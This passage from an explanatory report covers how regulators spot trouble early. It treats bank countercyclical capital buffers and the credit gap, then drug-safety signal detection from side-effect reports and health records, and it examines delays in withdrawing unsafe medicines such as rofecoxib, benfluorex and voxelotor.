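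| Extra capital at the end of 2006 (billion euros) | As published | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 182.2 | 0.7 |
| Denmark | 25.8 | 3.5 |
| Sweden | 17.5 | 1.9 |
| Czech Republic | 6.9 | 0.3 |
| Seven euro-area countries | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Total | 287.5 | 61.5 |

The corrected total is about a quarter of the cost to governments. The table leaves out the United Kingdom, where the guide gave 1.84 per cent, so the true figure would be higher. But to cover the remaining 180 billion euros, British banks would have needed almost 10 trillion euros of risk-weighted assets, more than ten times the Spanish figure.

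Döme and Sigmund call their estimate an upper bound because it assumes that banks would have met the requirement entirely with new capital. Some would probably have counted spare capital they already had. The estimate is also a total for Europe, so it does not show which countries' banks would have held the extra capital. Extra capital in Spanish banks could not have covered losses in Belgium, where the guide had dropped to zero by the third quarter of 2005, or in the Netherlands, where it was zero throughout 2006. Belgium and the Netherlands both appear in databases of banking crises for 2007 to 2009.

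The guide does better as a warning. It would have been positive at some point in 2005 or 2006 in about 20 countries, and the crisis hit nearly all of them hard. Yet this was not an independent test either. The Basel Committee designed the guide after the crisis, and according to the Danish Systemic Risk Council's *The countercyclical capital buffer*, the gap features so prominently in international recommendations because of its record of predicting crises. An indicator chosen because it fits past crises will look good when applied to one of them. A proper test needs crises that happened after regulators fixed the formula. The pandemic did, but it did not begin with a credit boom, so it is little evidence of how well the gap predicts crises that do.

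### A year's notice to build, none to release

Regulators usually give banks 12 months' notice of an increase. Without that notice, banks short of capital might cut lending to comply. A release takes effect at once because it is meant to help banks already under pressure.

The notice period uses up much of the warning time. Earlier research found that the gap could signal a banking crisis two to three years ahead. Data take about six months to arrive and the notice takes another 12, so a regulator who decided as soon as the data arrived would have the capital in place 18 months after the warning appeared. That leaves six to 18 months for hesitation, argument and raising the rate in several steps. Germany's buffer shows that a decision gives little protection until it takes effect.

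Releasing buffers was much easier. Of the 17 countries with a positive rate, 11 released all of it after the pandemic began, and the other six kept some in place. Miettinen and Nier found no sign that supervisors' caution had prevented releases, although there had been worry beforehand that it might.

A release works only if banks believe it will last. A bank that expects the requirement to return within months has reason to keep the spare capital. Research on the euro area found that releases supported lending more when regulators had convinced banks that the lower requirement would stay in place for some time.

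### Changing the default

Some regulators responded to the empty buffers by looking for a better indicator. Slovakia combines several measures into an index called the Cyclogram, and Ireland prefers its own version of the credit gap. An increasing number of regulators have instead adopted a positive neutral rate, which requires banks to maintain a buffer even when risk is neither high nor low. The Basel Committee announced in September 2022 that it supported countries that chose to do this.

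Under the original guide, the rate is zero unless the regulator finds excessive credit. A positive neutral rate might be 1 or 2 per cent, and it applies unless banks are under stress or still recovering from it. The regulator can still raise the rate if credit booms, but no longer has to predict a crisis to have a buffer it can release. Miettinen and Nier say this eases the burden of proof on regulators, who had been expected to produce evidence of excessive credit and looming risks before imposing a buffer.

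The change also means that regulators no longer have to forecast a banking crisis years ahead. They have to recognise one that has started, which is easier because they can look at falling bank shares, unpaid loans and surveys of whether banks are turning borrowers away. For countries with poor data, Miettinen and Nier suggest an even simpler version, with one fixed rate in normal times and zero in a crisis.

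Regulators still have to choose the neutral rate. Lithuania chose 1 per cent because bank losses in past downturns had averaged about 1 per cent of risk-weighted assets. The Dutch central bank set its rate at 2 per cent, half the highest accumulated losses since the financial crisis.

Past banking crises give some support for a buffer that does not depend on credit growth. Miettinen and Nier estimated how large a buffer would have covered the losses from past crises in 67 countries. In advanced economies, banks would have needed a buffer of about 3 per cent after slow credit growth and 7.5 per cent after fast growth. In emerging economies, they would have needed about 6 and 7 per cent, so credit growth made little difference. Miettinen and Nier warn against relying on the exact figures, which depend on rough assumptions about how much of each bad loan a bank recovers. Still, a regulator who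 waited for a credit boom before requiring a buffer would have been unprepared for some expensive crises.

In Döme and Sigmund's data, four countries (the Czech Republic, Iceland, Norway and Sweden) count as having a positive neutral rate from the start of 2015. Lithuania, Denmark, Ireland, Estonia and the Netherlands had joined them by the end of 2023. The United Kingdom, which their sample excludes, has one too. Countries with this policy had rates about one percentage point higher than the others, and the policy accounted for far more of the variation between countries than the Basel guide did. This is to be expected, since the policy usually keeps a country's rate above zero, but it means that the choice of default made more difference than the indicator.

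### What the extra capital costs

Banks object that capital requirements reduce lending and profits, and a neutral rate makes them hold extra capital even in ordinary years. Under the old guide, a buffer raised on a false alarm would have ended when the gap fell, but a neutral buffer stays in place until a crisis.

Most of the evidence that Miettinen and Nier collect suggests that the cost is small if regulators raise the buffer gradually. Studies gathered by the Basel Committee estimate a long-run loss of 0.02 to 0.35 per cent of GDP for each percentage point of extra capital. A study of Switzerland found that a one-point rise in the buffer added 0.08 percentage points to mortgage rates. When Lithuania raised its buffer by half a point in 2017, the central bank expected borrowing costs to rise by 0.07 points, annual credit growth to fall by half a point, and the effect on the economy to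 fade soon. Costs are higher when regulators demand capital during a crisis. They are also higher for small banks with little capital to spare and for the small firms that borrow from them.

The cost is low partly because many banks already have more capital than they need. They can meet a new requirement by relabelling some of the excess, but the buffer is then less valuable because it adds hardly any capital to the system. It helps mainly by stopping banks from paying that capital out to shareholders before a crisis.

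The benefits of release are easier to see in banks that were short of capital. In Slovenia, a rule change around the time of the 2008 crisis reduced banks' capital requirements by nearly one percentage point on average. Firms received 11 per cent more credit from a bank if its buffer after the change was one percentage point larger. Studies of Hong Kong, the euro area and the United Kingdom found that releases during the pandemic also supported lending, especially by banks close to their requirements. But governments were also guaranteeing loans and supporting incomes, and many regulators had restricted dividends. Bank losses stayed low, so the pandemic did not show whether banks would use a released buffer to keep lending while their losses were mounting.

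## Finding a signal in side-effect reports

The credit gap comes from national statistics that cover nearly all lending. Drug regulators have less complete data, because much of what they know about a medicine on sale comes from people who chose to report a problem. Crossing a threshold only prompts them to examine the case reports more closely.

### Why trials miss rare harms

A trial of 3,000 patients in which nobody suffers liver failure doesn't show that the drug never causes it. If the true risk per patient is p, the chance that all n patients escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on the risk is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

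(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a trial of 3,000 patients finds no cases of a side effect, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by what statisticians call the rule of three. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, the trial has only a 26 per cent chance of including a case, but about 200 people would suffer the side effect once two million used the drug. Trials also tend to exclude pregnant women and people with several illnesses, and many end before harms that develop slowly appear.

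### Who reports, and what a report leaves out

Under spontaneous reporting, a doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects a side effect tells the regulator or the manufacturer. Manufacturers must pass these reports on to the regulator, within 15 days in the United States if the reaction is serious and unexpected. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built a database called FAERS for these reports, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs one called EudraVigilance. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre manages VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, which combines reports from national regulators.

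According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the EudraVigilance database received about 1.77 million reports in 2025 on medicines already on sale. Companies sent 86 per cent of them and national regulators sent the rest. About 6 per cent originally came from European patients. The reports covered only 1.13 million cases, because a follow-up counts as a new report. Several people may also report the same case separately, and EMA checked more than 200,000 pairs of possible duplicates.

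A good report gives the patient's age and sex, the dose, the time from treatment to reaction, and the outcome. Many reports lack some of this. The Uppsala centre scores each report's completeness, starting at 1 and lowering the score for each missing item. The average across VigiBase in August 2020 was 0.46.

Even a perfect report can't show how many other people took the drug without harm. Twenty reports of liver failure might come from 1,000 users, which would be alarming, or from 10 million. Without knowing the number of users, a regulator can't calculate the risk from a count of reports.

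### Comparing a drug with the rest of the database

Disproportionality analysis is a way of working without the number of users. It compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction with the share for all other drugs. In this invented example, the database holds 600 reports on a new drug:

| | Liver failure | Any other reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 12 | b = 588 | 600 |
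| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 99,500 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = 2% / 0.5% = 4

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = 4.06

The two ratios are close because liver failure is a small part of both rows. They show only that liver failure makes up four times as large a share of the new drug's reports as of other drugs' reports, not that the new drug's users are four times as likely to suffer it.

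A common screening rule flags a drug and reaction if the PRR is at least 2, chi-squared is at least 4, and there are at least three cases. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. Liver failure appears in 512 of the 100,600 reports, so the drug's 600 reports should include about three cases, but they include 12. For each cell, the difference between the observed and expected counts is squared and divided by the expected count. The results add up to about 26.5, well above the threshold of 4, and the rule flags the pair.

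*Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, an analysis of reports to the FDA, also applied an ROR rule that flags a pair if the lower end of the ratio's 95 per cent confidence interval is above 1. Here the interval is 2.3 to 7.2, so this rule flags the pair too.

These ratios become erratic when the counts are very small. If 0.01 reports are expected for some pair and one arrives, the ratio is 100, but it rests on a single report. Bayesian methods start by assuming that the drug and the reaction are unrelated and give that assumption less weight as reports accumulate, so they "shrink" a ratio based on few reports towards 1. The Uppsala centre does this by adding half a report to both the observed and the expected number. The single report then gives a ratio of 1.5/0.51, or about 3. With 100 reports where one was expected, the ratio is still 100.5/1.5, or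 67, because it rests on far more evidence.

### How the ratios mislead

Most side effects are never reported to a database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review of 37 studies in 12 countries, found that a median of 94 per cent went unreported, with the middle half of the estimates between 82 and 98 per cent. In studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85 per cent. Reporting also varies widely by place. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites 674 Canadian cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away. Only 4 per cent of them were reported to the national scheme. At one Australian centre, 71.6 per cent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file.

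If the same share of reports were missing for every drug and reaction, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) would stay the same, although small clusters might disappear. The true number of cases is harder to estimate, because ten reports would represent about 56 cases if 82 per cent go unreported, but 500 if 98 per cent do.

Publicity can increase reports of side effects. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, changed the inactive ingredients of the version it sold in New Zealand. The country had received 14 reports of side effects in the previous 30 years, but it received more than 1,400 in the next 18 months, amid heavy media coverage. Tests found nothing wrong with the active ingredient, and the size of the rise reflected public attention more than the tablets themselves.

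Reports about one drug can also hide a problem with another, which is called masking. If the example also included an old drug well known for liver damage, with 5,000 reports, 2,000 of them of liver failure, the share of reports for all other drugs that mention liver failure would rise from 0.5 to 2.4 per cent. The new drug's PRR would fall from 4 to 0.84, and the rule would no longer flag it, even though its own reports had not changed. Analysts who suspect masking can remove the old drug and recalculate. The flood of COVID-19 reports made masking a practical concern, and EMA lists a study of its effect among its recently completed work.

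Another problem is confounding, where something else explains the link. EMA's *Signal management* warns that the patient's illness or another medicine may have caused the reaction. A diabetes drug, for example, will get reports of heart attacks partly because people with diabetes have more of them. The ratio compares those patients with people taking all other medicines, so it can be high even if the drug doesn't cause heart attacks.

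### How often the flags are right

Nobody has a complete list of true side effects, so any measure of accuracy depends on what analysts use as the right answer. *Web-Based Signal Detection Using Medical Forums Data in France* tried several rules on posts by patients and reported their accuracy for 422 pairs of drugs and events:

| Rule | Share of benchmark signals found (sensitivity) | Share of other pairs wrongly flagged |
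|---|---|---|
| PRR, chi-squared and three cases | 31.9% | 6.0% |
| Bayesian rule used with VigiBase | 33.3% | 5.8% |
| Fisher's exact test | 50.6% | 13.9% |

The test that found the most signals also raised the most false alarms. But the benchmark appears to have been statistical flags in VigiBase, not proven harms, so the figures mainly measure how well forum posts reproduce VigiBase. They would probably be different for doctors' reports.

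Of the 4,520 signals that regulators, companies and researchers made public between 1986 and 2020, only 54 per cent had crossed the Bayesian threshold in VigiBase by the year of the announcement. That figure overstates how well such statistics detect signals, since about a third of the signals came from disproportionality analyses in the first place. Some of the signals may also have been wrong, so the figure isn't a true sensitivity rate. Still, it suggests that a regulator who waited for the threshold would have caught many signals late or missed them.

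### From a flag to a recommendation

EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) recommends that regulators in the European Union screen EudraVigilance at least every six months, with the exact interval depending on the medicine. Suppose the new drug's 12 cases of liver failure appear in a monthly screening report.

The next step is validation, which is mostly reading. Staff check whether the leaflet already mentions liver failure, remove duplicates, and look for other explanations. They might find that two reports describe the same patient and that three other patients had hepatitis, which leaves eight cases. If several of those patients recovered after they stopped the drug, and one fell ill again on restarting it, the evidence is much stronger than the ratio alone. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* describes a similar sequence at the Uppsala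 centre, where staff follow the statistics with a quick manual check and specialists then examine the remaining cases in depth.

A validated signal goes to a lead assessor or lead country, which has 30 days to confirm that EMA's safety committee, the PRAC, should take it up. Confirmation doesn't mean that the drug caused the harm. The committee decides how urgent the signal is and may ask the manufacturer for more data. According to EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026), the manufacturer usually has two months to reply, and the committee has 60 days to assess the reply. Either period can be shorter or longer, and there may be several rounds.

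The committee can then recommend continued monitoring, a new warning, a further study or a formal review of the medicine's licence. During its first six years, from 2012 to 2018, the median time from confirmation of a signal to a recommendation for reducing the risk was five months, and the fastest recommendation took five days. Under a quicker route for emergencies, a company that identifies a safety problem needing urgent attention must notify regulators within three working days.

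EMA reports these numbers for 2025:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Potential signals that EMA reviewed | 1,201 |
| Closed without validation | 894 |
| Kept under observation | 99 |
| Review still open | 175 |
| Validated by EMA and assessed by the committee | 33 |
| Validated by national regulators and assessed by the committee | 27 |
| **All signals assessed by the committee** | **60** |
| Change to the product information | 26 |
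| Routine monitoring only | 12 |
| Assessment still open | 21 |
| Formal review | 1 |

EMA closed 87 per cent of the potential signals it had finished reviewing. This is not quite a false-positive rate, because EMA also closes a case when the leaflet already covers the reaction. The statistics also did not produce all of the cases. Screening EudraVigilance produced 68 per cent, the scientific literature 27 per cent and other regulators most of the rest.

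The 26 changes to product information ranged from eyelash growth with afatinib, a cancer drug, to blood cancers with clozapine, an antipsychotic. The one formal review concerned a live chikungunya vaccine, after elderly people needed hospital treatment. So a successful signal usually leads to better information for doctors, and the drug stays on sale.

Europe also tried to get companies to find more signals. Under a pilot that began in February 2018, companies with medicines on a selected list had to search EudraVigilance and notify regulators of validated signals. By the end of 2025 they had sent 61 standalone notices. Regulators considered 13 valid, and one reached the committee. The 61 notices understate what companies found, because companies could also report signals in their periodic safety reports or by applying to change a leaflet, so the pilot's return is not as poor as it looks.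 EMA says companies have not had to send these notices since August 2025. They must still monitor the database and update their product information.

### Events that bypass the statistics

Some conditions are so serious, and so often caused by medicines, that regulators don't want to wait for a ratio. EMA keeps a list of these conditions, called designated medical events, which had 62 terms in January 2023. Staff give reports of them special attention regardless of the statistics, and EMA describes the list as a safety net.

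If the list speeds things up, signals about these events should become public sooner. Of the 4,520 signals, 919 concerned designated events. These were based on somewhat fewer reports than the others, with a median of 15 against 20, but the median time from the first VigiBase report to the announcement was nine or ten years for both groups.

This is a rough test of EMA's list because many of the signals came from outside Europe or predated the current European process, which began in 2012. But the difference was small even for signals announced between 2006 and 2020, with medians of nine years for designated events and ten for the rest.

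Report quality was associated with a much larger difference. When reports were well documented, with an average completeness score above 0.8, the median was two years for designated events and three for others. Complete reports probably help, since an assessor can judge the cause without chasing missing details. But doctors may also write fuller reports when a case is striking, and striking cases would be handled faster anyway.

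Ten years exaggerates how slow regulators were, because the first report of any pair may well be a coincidence. But the delay was also long from later starting points, with a median of seven years from the third report and six from when the pair became statistically disproportionate. EMA's deadlines apply only after someone has validated a signal, and most of the delay seems to come before that.

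### Searching health records

Active surveillance removes the need to wait for someone to report. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build such a system, which became Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their records on their own computers in a common format. The FDA sends them a program, they run it, and they return mostly summary results. Because the records include people who took a drug without trouble, analysts can calculate how often a harm occurs and compare it with the rate among users of another drug. (For vaccines, they can also compare it with the rate expected without vaccination.)

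An early use involved dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in the United States in 2010. The FDA received many more reports of serious bleeding for dabigatran than for warfarin, the older alternative. But analysts searched the insurance records and found that new users of dabigatran did not bleed more often than new users of warfarin. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding and had little reason to report another case.

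That first comparison did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. In 2014 the FDA published a larger study of older Americans that did. It found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the stomach and intestines. The spontaneous reports had pointed to a real problem in one part of the body but had given a misleading picture of the drug overall.

The FDA now uses Sentinel both to investigate suspected harms and to scan for unsuspected ones. The law requires the agency to consider whether Sentinel would be sufficient before it orders a company to run a safety study. Europe has its own network of health databases, DARWIN EU, but is less advanced in using it to find signals. EMA reports that in 2025 its working group on methods unanimously made using such data in signal management a priority for future work.

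Health records also have gaps. Insurance claims often miss medicines bought without a prescription, and a billing code may not distinguish a mild case from a severe one. The records may also cover too few people to reveal a rare harm. If 50,000 people in the linked records take a new drug and the risk is 1 in 100,000, analysts should expect an average of 0.5 cases. The first warning of such a harm may still be a report from a doctor whose patient is not in the linked records.

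## From signal to withdrawal: how long unsafe drugs stay on sale

Regulators respond to most confirmed signals by changing the information that comes with a medicine. Occasionally the medicine leaves the market, and several research groups have measured how long that takes.

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, medical databases and textbooks for prescription medicines that a regulator or manufacturer had withdrawn because of side effects. They found 462, nearly all withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. For each drug, they counted the years from the earliest published report they found of the side effect that later ended its sales to the first withdrawal in any country. The median delay was six years, and the middle half of the delays ran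 from one year to 15. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years and the middle half ran from zero to eight.

The evidence was usually thin, with case reports the best available before withdrawal for 71 per cent of the drugs. The share was 35 per cent among drugs launched from 2000 to 2008, but there were only 26 of those.

### Did regulators get faster?

Onakpoya and colleagues found that the first report of a side effect came sooner after launch for newer drugs, but that the time from that report to withdrawal did not consistently fall. Drugs with an early first report were not withdrawn any sooner after that report than other drugs.

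Rawson (2016), in *Drug safety*, drew a different conclusion from the same data. He grouped the drugs by launch date and found that the median time from first report to withdrawal fell from 16 years for drugs launched before 1961 to five years for 1961–1975, two for 1976–1990 and one for 1991–2013. He also objected that the older drugs provide little evidence about modern regulation, since 23 of them date from before 1900.

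The objection is fair, but the fall in the average delay is partly an illusion, because a study misses withdrawals that happen after it ends. Suppose every drug gets its first report a year after launch, and half are withdrawn two years after that report and the other half 12 years after it. A study that ends in 2013 will include both groups among drugs launched in 1990, with an average delay of seven years. Among drugs launched in 2005, it will include only the group withdrawn after two years, so the average will seem to have dropped to two years. Some of the improvement is probably real, because drug monitoring hardly existed before the 1960s, but these data can't show how much.

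### Why the same researchers found different delays

The same three researchers found a median of only one year in *Worldwide withdrawal of medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), which covers 40 drugs withdrawn from every country where they had been on sale. Their earlier paper, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015), covers 95 drugs withdrawn at least partly because of deaths. Among the 81 launched after 1950, 38 per cent were first withdrawn within a year of the first reported death, 15 per cent during the second year and 47 per cent after more than two years, so the median falls in the second year.

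These results are compatible because they cover different groups of drugs. Deaths played a part in 68 per cent of the worldwide withdrawals but only 25 per cent of the 462. Manufacturers also started most of the worldwide withdrawals, and a manufacturer can stop selling a drug everywhere at once without having to prove anything. The delay also varied with the type of death. Withdrawal took an average of 13 years after the first reported death when patients had died of overdoses, compared with four years when they had died at normal doses.

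Other researchers measured from a later starting point. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, followed 528 drugs that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009. Twenty-two of them later left the market, 11 after a serious safety warning. Lane, Lynn and Shakir (2018), in *Investigation assessing the publicly available evidence supporting postmarketing withdrawals, revocations and suspensions*, measured the time from the start of the regulator's formal review in 18 European cases.

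| Drugs | Clock starts | Clock stops | Median delay (middle half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 462 withdrawn in at least one country | First published reaction | First withdrawal | 6 years (1–15) |
| Those launched after 1960 | First published reaction | First withdrawal | 3 years (0–8) |
| 81 linked to deaths, launched after 1950 | First reported death | First withdrawal | Between 1 and 2 years |
| 40 withdrawn worldwide | First published reaction | Worldwide withdrawal | 1 year (0–5.8) |
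| 11 withdrawn in Canada after a warning | First serious warning | Canadian withdrawal | 329 days (119–893) |
| 18 withdrawn or suspended in Europe | Start of formal review | Regulator's decision | 204.5 days (143–535) |

Much of the delay therefore seems to come before the formal review. Halving the length of the review would shorten the delay by about three months.

### The drugs that nobody counted

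All of these studies leave out harmful drugs that were never withdrawn, so the medians understate how long harmful drugs stay on sale. The medians also count only the time to the first withdrawal, even if other countries go on selling the drug. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. African countries withdrew the fewest products on average.

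A single figure for the delay before a drug's withdrawal can leave out much of what happened. The first recorded death linked to metamizole, a painkiller, was in 1952, and Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974, which Onakpoya and colleagues would count as a delay of 22 years. But Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, India acted only in the 2010s, and other countries kept it on sale with a changed label.

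Withdrawals are also a small share of the actions regulators take on unsafe drugs. A Yale team followed the 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, and Scientific American's *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* reports that 71 of them later needed a major safety action. Drug Discovery & Development's *One in three drugs found to pose safety risks post FDA approval* reports that these actions included 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent warnings on an American drug label) and 59 public safety announcements, but only three withdrawals.

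*US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026), the newest dataset, mostly covers who removes drugs and why. It lists 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026. Bindel and Seifert attribute 78 removals to the FDA and 88 to manufacturers, whose decisions have predominated since the 1990s. Many of the manufacturers' decisions were commercial. FDA and manufacturer removals are hard to separate; for example, Bindel and Seifert class rofecoxib as banned by the FDA, although its manufacturer withdrew it.

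### Rofecoxib: four and a half years of argument

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in the United States in 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach bleeding, and Merck hoped rofecoxib would cause less. The VIGOR trial compared rofecoxib with naproxen in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck had the results in March 2000, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published them that November.

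Serious stomach and gut complications were about half as common with rofecoxib as with naproxen. Heart attacks were several times as common, with 20 in the rofecoxib group and four in the naproxen group. The published article left out three of the 20 heart attacks, and the journal's editors publicly objected to the omission five years later.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80 per cent of heart attacks, whereas aspirin, which doctors prescribe for that purpose, prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. But with only 24 heart attacks, chance could have exaggerated the difference, and both explanations could have been partly right.

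The FDA's outside advisers discussed Vioxx's heart risk in February 2001. The agency then negotiated the label's wording with Merck, and the label did not change until April 2002. A placebo trial designed to measure heart risk could have settled the dispute, but the FDA had no general power to order one for a drug already on sale.

The decisive evidence came from a trial testing whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps. This time Merck compared the drug with a placebo. Of the roughly 1,300 patients in each group, 46 on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it.

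Jüni and colleagues argued later that year that pooling the existing trials could have revealed the risk by the end of 2000. Onakpoya and colleagues cite this as a case for rapid reviews of accumulating evidence. It is a good case, although VIGOR supplied many of the heart attacks in the pooled data, so the dispute over naproxen still partly applied to the pooled result.

The disagreement continued after the withdrawal. In February 2005 the FDA's advisers voted 17 to 15 that rofecoxib could return to the market, since some patients did badly on other painkillers, but Merck never relaunched it.

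### Benfluorex: a warning from a related drug

The French company Servier sold benfluorex as Mediator from 1976. Its official uses were treating high blood fats and, later, diabetes in overweight people, but doctors also prescribed it for weight loss. The body converts benfluorex into norfenfluramine, which it also produces from the appetite suppressants fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine. Those two drugs left the market in 1997 because they damaged heart valves. Canada had approved dexfenfluramine 14 months earlier, according to Lexchin's dates.

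Benfluorex stayed on sale in France for another 12 years. French officials had been looking into it since the 1990s because it resembled fenfluramine, and a cardiologist in Marseille reported a case of valve damage in 1999. Sales ended in Switzerland in 1998 and in Spain and Italy over the following years. Servier described these withdrawals as commercial decisions. Such explanations can leave other regulators without a warning. Onakpoya and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the manufacturer of the antidepressant nefazodone cited commercial reasons while European regulators cited liver damage.

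In 2007 Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, began to investigate patients who had taken benfluorex. She and her colleagues found that 19 of 27 patients with an unexplained leak in a heart valve had used the drug, against three of 54 comparison patients. In insurance records for about a million people with diabetes, hospital admissions for leaking valves were about three times as common among users. France suspended sales in November 2009. Estimates of deaths from the drug in France range from about 500 to 2,000.

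In March 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and involuntary manslaughter, and fined the French medicines agency for negligence. An appeal court added a fraud conviction in December 2023 and ordered Servier to repay health insurers more than 415 million euros. Servier said it would appeal again. The company's conduct explains part of the delay, but the agency also had enough information to act sooner, because it knew about fenfluramine and had its own case reports.

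### Voxelotor: 58 days

Voxelotor, a treatment for sickle cell disease that Pfizer sold as Oxbryta, left the market much faster. The FDA had approved it in November 2019 under an accelerated procedure, because it raised patients' haemoglobin. Later trials were to test whether it also prevented complications. In one of these, of 236 children at raised risk of stroke, eight children on voxelotor died, compared with two on placebo. A second trial also had more deaths than expected. EMA opened a review on 29 July 2024, and Pfizer withdrew the drug worldwide on 25 September.

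| | Rofecoxib | Benfluorex in France | Voxelotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | March 2000: VIGOR results | 1999: report of valve damage (related drugs withdrawn in 1997) | Before July 2024: deaths in trials |
| Recognised signal | February 2001: FDA advisers meet | 1990s: officials start looking into the drug | July 2024: EMA review |
| Decision | September 2004, by the manufacturer | November 2009, by the regulator | September 2024, by the manufacturer |
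| Restriction in force | At once | Within days | At once |
| End of exposure | Probably within weeks | Probably within weeks | Probably within weeks |

The French dates don't follow the usual order, because officials suspected benfluorex before anyone in France had reported a damaged heart valve. The last row also understates the harm from benfluorex, since a damaged valve may need surgery years after the patient's last tablet.

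Voxelotor's trial had a placebo group, so a protective rival drug could not explain the difference in deaths. The cause was still uncertain, because ten deaths is a small number and several patients had died of infections, including malaria. Pfizer withdrew the drug anyway, which was easier because nobody had yet shown that it prevented serious complications. The speed was hard on patients who felt better on voxelotor and had to stop at short notice. The 58 days cover only the last stage, since the drug had been on sale for nearly five years.

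### Steps short of withdrawal

Regulators have many options milder than withdrawal. They can add a side effect to the leaflet, strengthen a warning, advise against use in certain patients, write to doctors, or require regular blood tests. They can also limit who may prescribe the drug, or suspend its licence until new evidence arrives.

These steps take up much of the time between signal and withdrawal. Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, followed 603 potential signals the FDA reported between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021, according to HealthDay (2022), the agency had resolved 68.5 per cent of them, and 78 per cent of the resolved signals had led to regulatory action, mostly label changes. The unresolved signals had been open for at least two years. According to *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines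 Agency*, about a third of the agency's alerts led to restrictions on a drug's use, while withdrawal was rare and usually followed several earlier alerts.

Regulators have no published threshold for moving from one step to the next. Lexchin found Health Canada's account of what prompts a safety action vague, and the time between Canada's first serious warning and a drug's withdrawal varied widely in his cases. It was 23 days for cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, and eight and a half years for sibutramine, a slimming drug.

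Regulators can also respond differently to the same evidence. When studies linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks, Europe took it off the market, but the United States, Canada and Australia kept it on sale under tight restrictions, as Rawson notes. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013, after a re-examination of a large trial did not confirm the risk. If the risk was not real, the restrictions were easier to reverse than a withdrawal.

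### Do warnings change what doctors prescribe?

Many drug warnings have had little effect. In 1998 the FDA strengthened its warning against giving cisapride, a heartburn drug, to people whose other medicines or illnesses made it dangerous to the heart. Smalley and colleagues (2000) checked prescriptions at three American sites. The share of users who should not have been taking the drug was 26, 30 and 60 per cent before the warning, and 24, 28 and 58 per cent a year later.

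Requests for monitoring can fail in the same way. Britain withdrew the diabetes drug troglitazone in 1997 because it damaged the liver, while the United States kept it on sale and told doctors to test patients' livers regularly. Graham and colleagues (2001) found that fewer than 5 per cent of patients had received all the recommended tests by their third month of treatment. The drug left the American market in March 2000. Canada issued a serious warning about rofecoxib in April 2002, but the drug was still the country's tenth most prescribed medicine in 2003.

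Other warnings reduce a drug's use too broadly and, when widely publicised, can keep it from patients who might need it. After the FDA warned in 2003 and 2004 that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in young people, Lu and colleagues (2014) found that use among American adolescents fell by about 31 per cent relative to the earlier trend. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which they used as a stand-in for suicide attempts, rose by about 22 per cent. Critics replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, so it is uncertain whether attempts rose.

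Simple instructions with heavy publicity therefore seem to have more effect than detailed ones that a doctor has to remember for each patient, such as those in the cisapride and troglitazone warnings.

### The powers that Congress added in 2007

Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which led to the Sentinel system, partly because of rofecoxib. Before the Act, the FDA mostly had to negotiate changes to a label, and its main threat was to begin withdrawing the drug's approval, a slow process that was out of proportion to a dispute about wording. It can now order a label change when new safety information appears, on a timetable of weeks. It can also order a manufacturer to run a study or trial of a serious risk after approval, and fine a company that doesn't comply.

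The Act also gave the FDA a formal option between a warning and a withdrawal, the Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), which can require measures such as special training for prescribers, registration of patients, or a test before each prescription. *How Safe Are New Drugs?* (2023), an analysis of American drugs from 1980 to 2021, found that REMS affected relatively few products and that 3 per cent of the drugs had left the market for safety reasons. *Radical transparency in post-market oversight of medicine safety* explains that the Act also requires the FDA to publish its potential signals every quarter, which allowed Dhodapkar and colleagues to count them.

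With these powers, the FDA could have ordered a new label for rofecoxib in 2001 and a placebo-controlled trial to settle the dispute over naproxen. The trial would still have taken years, and the Act doesn't say whether patients should keep taking a drug in the meantime.

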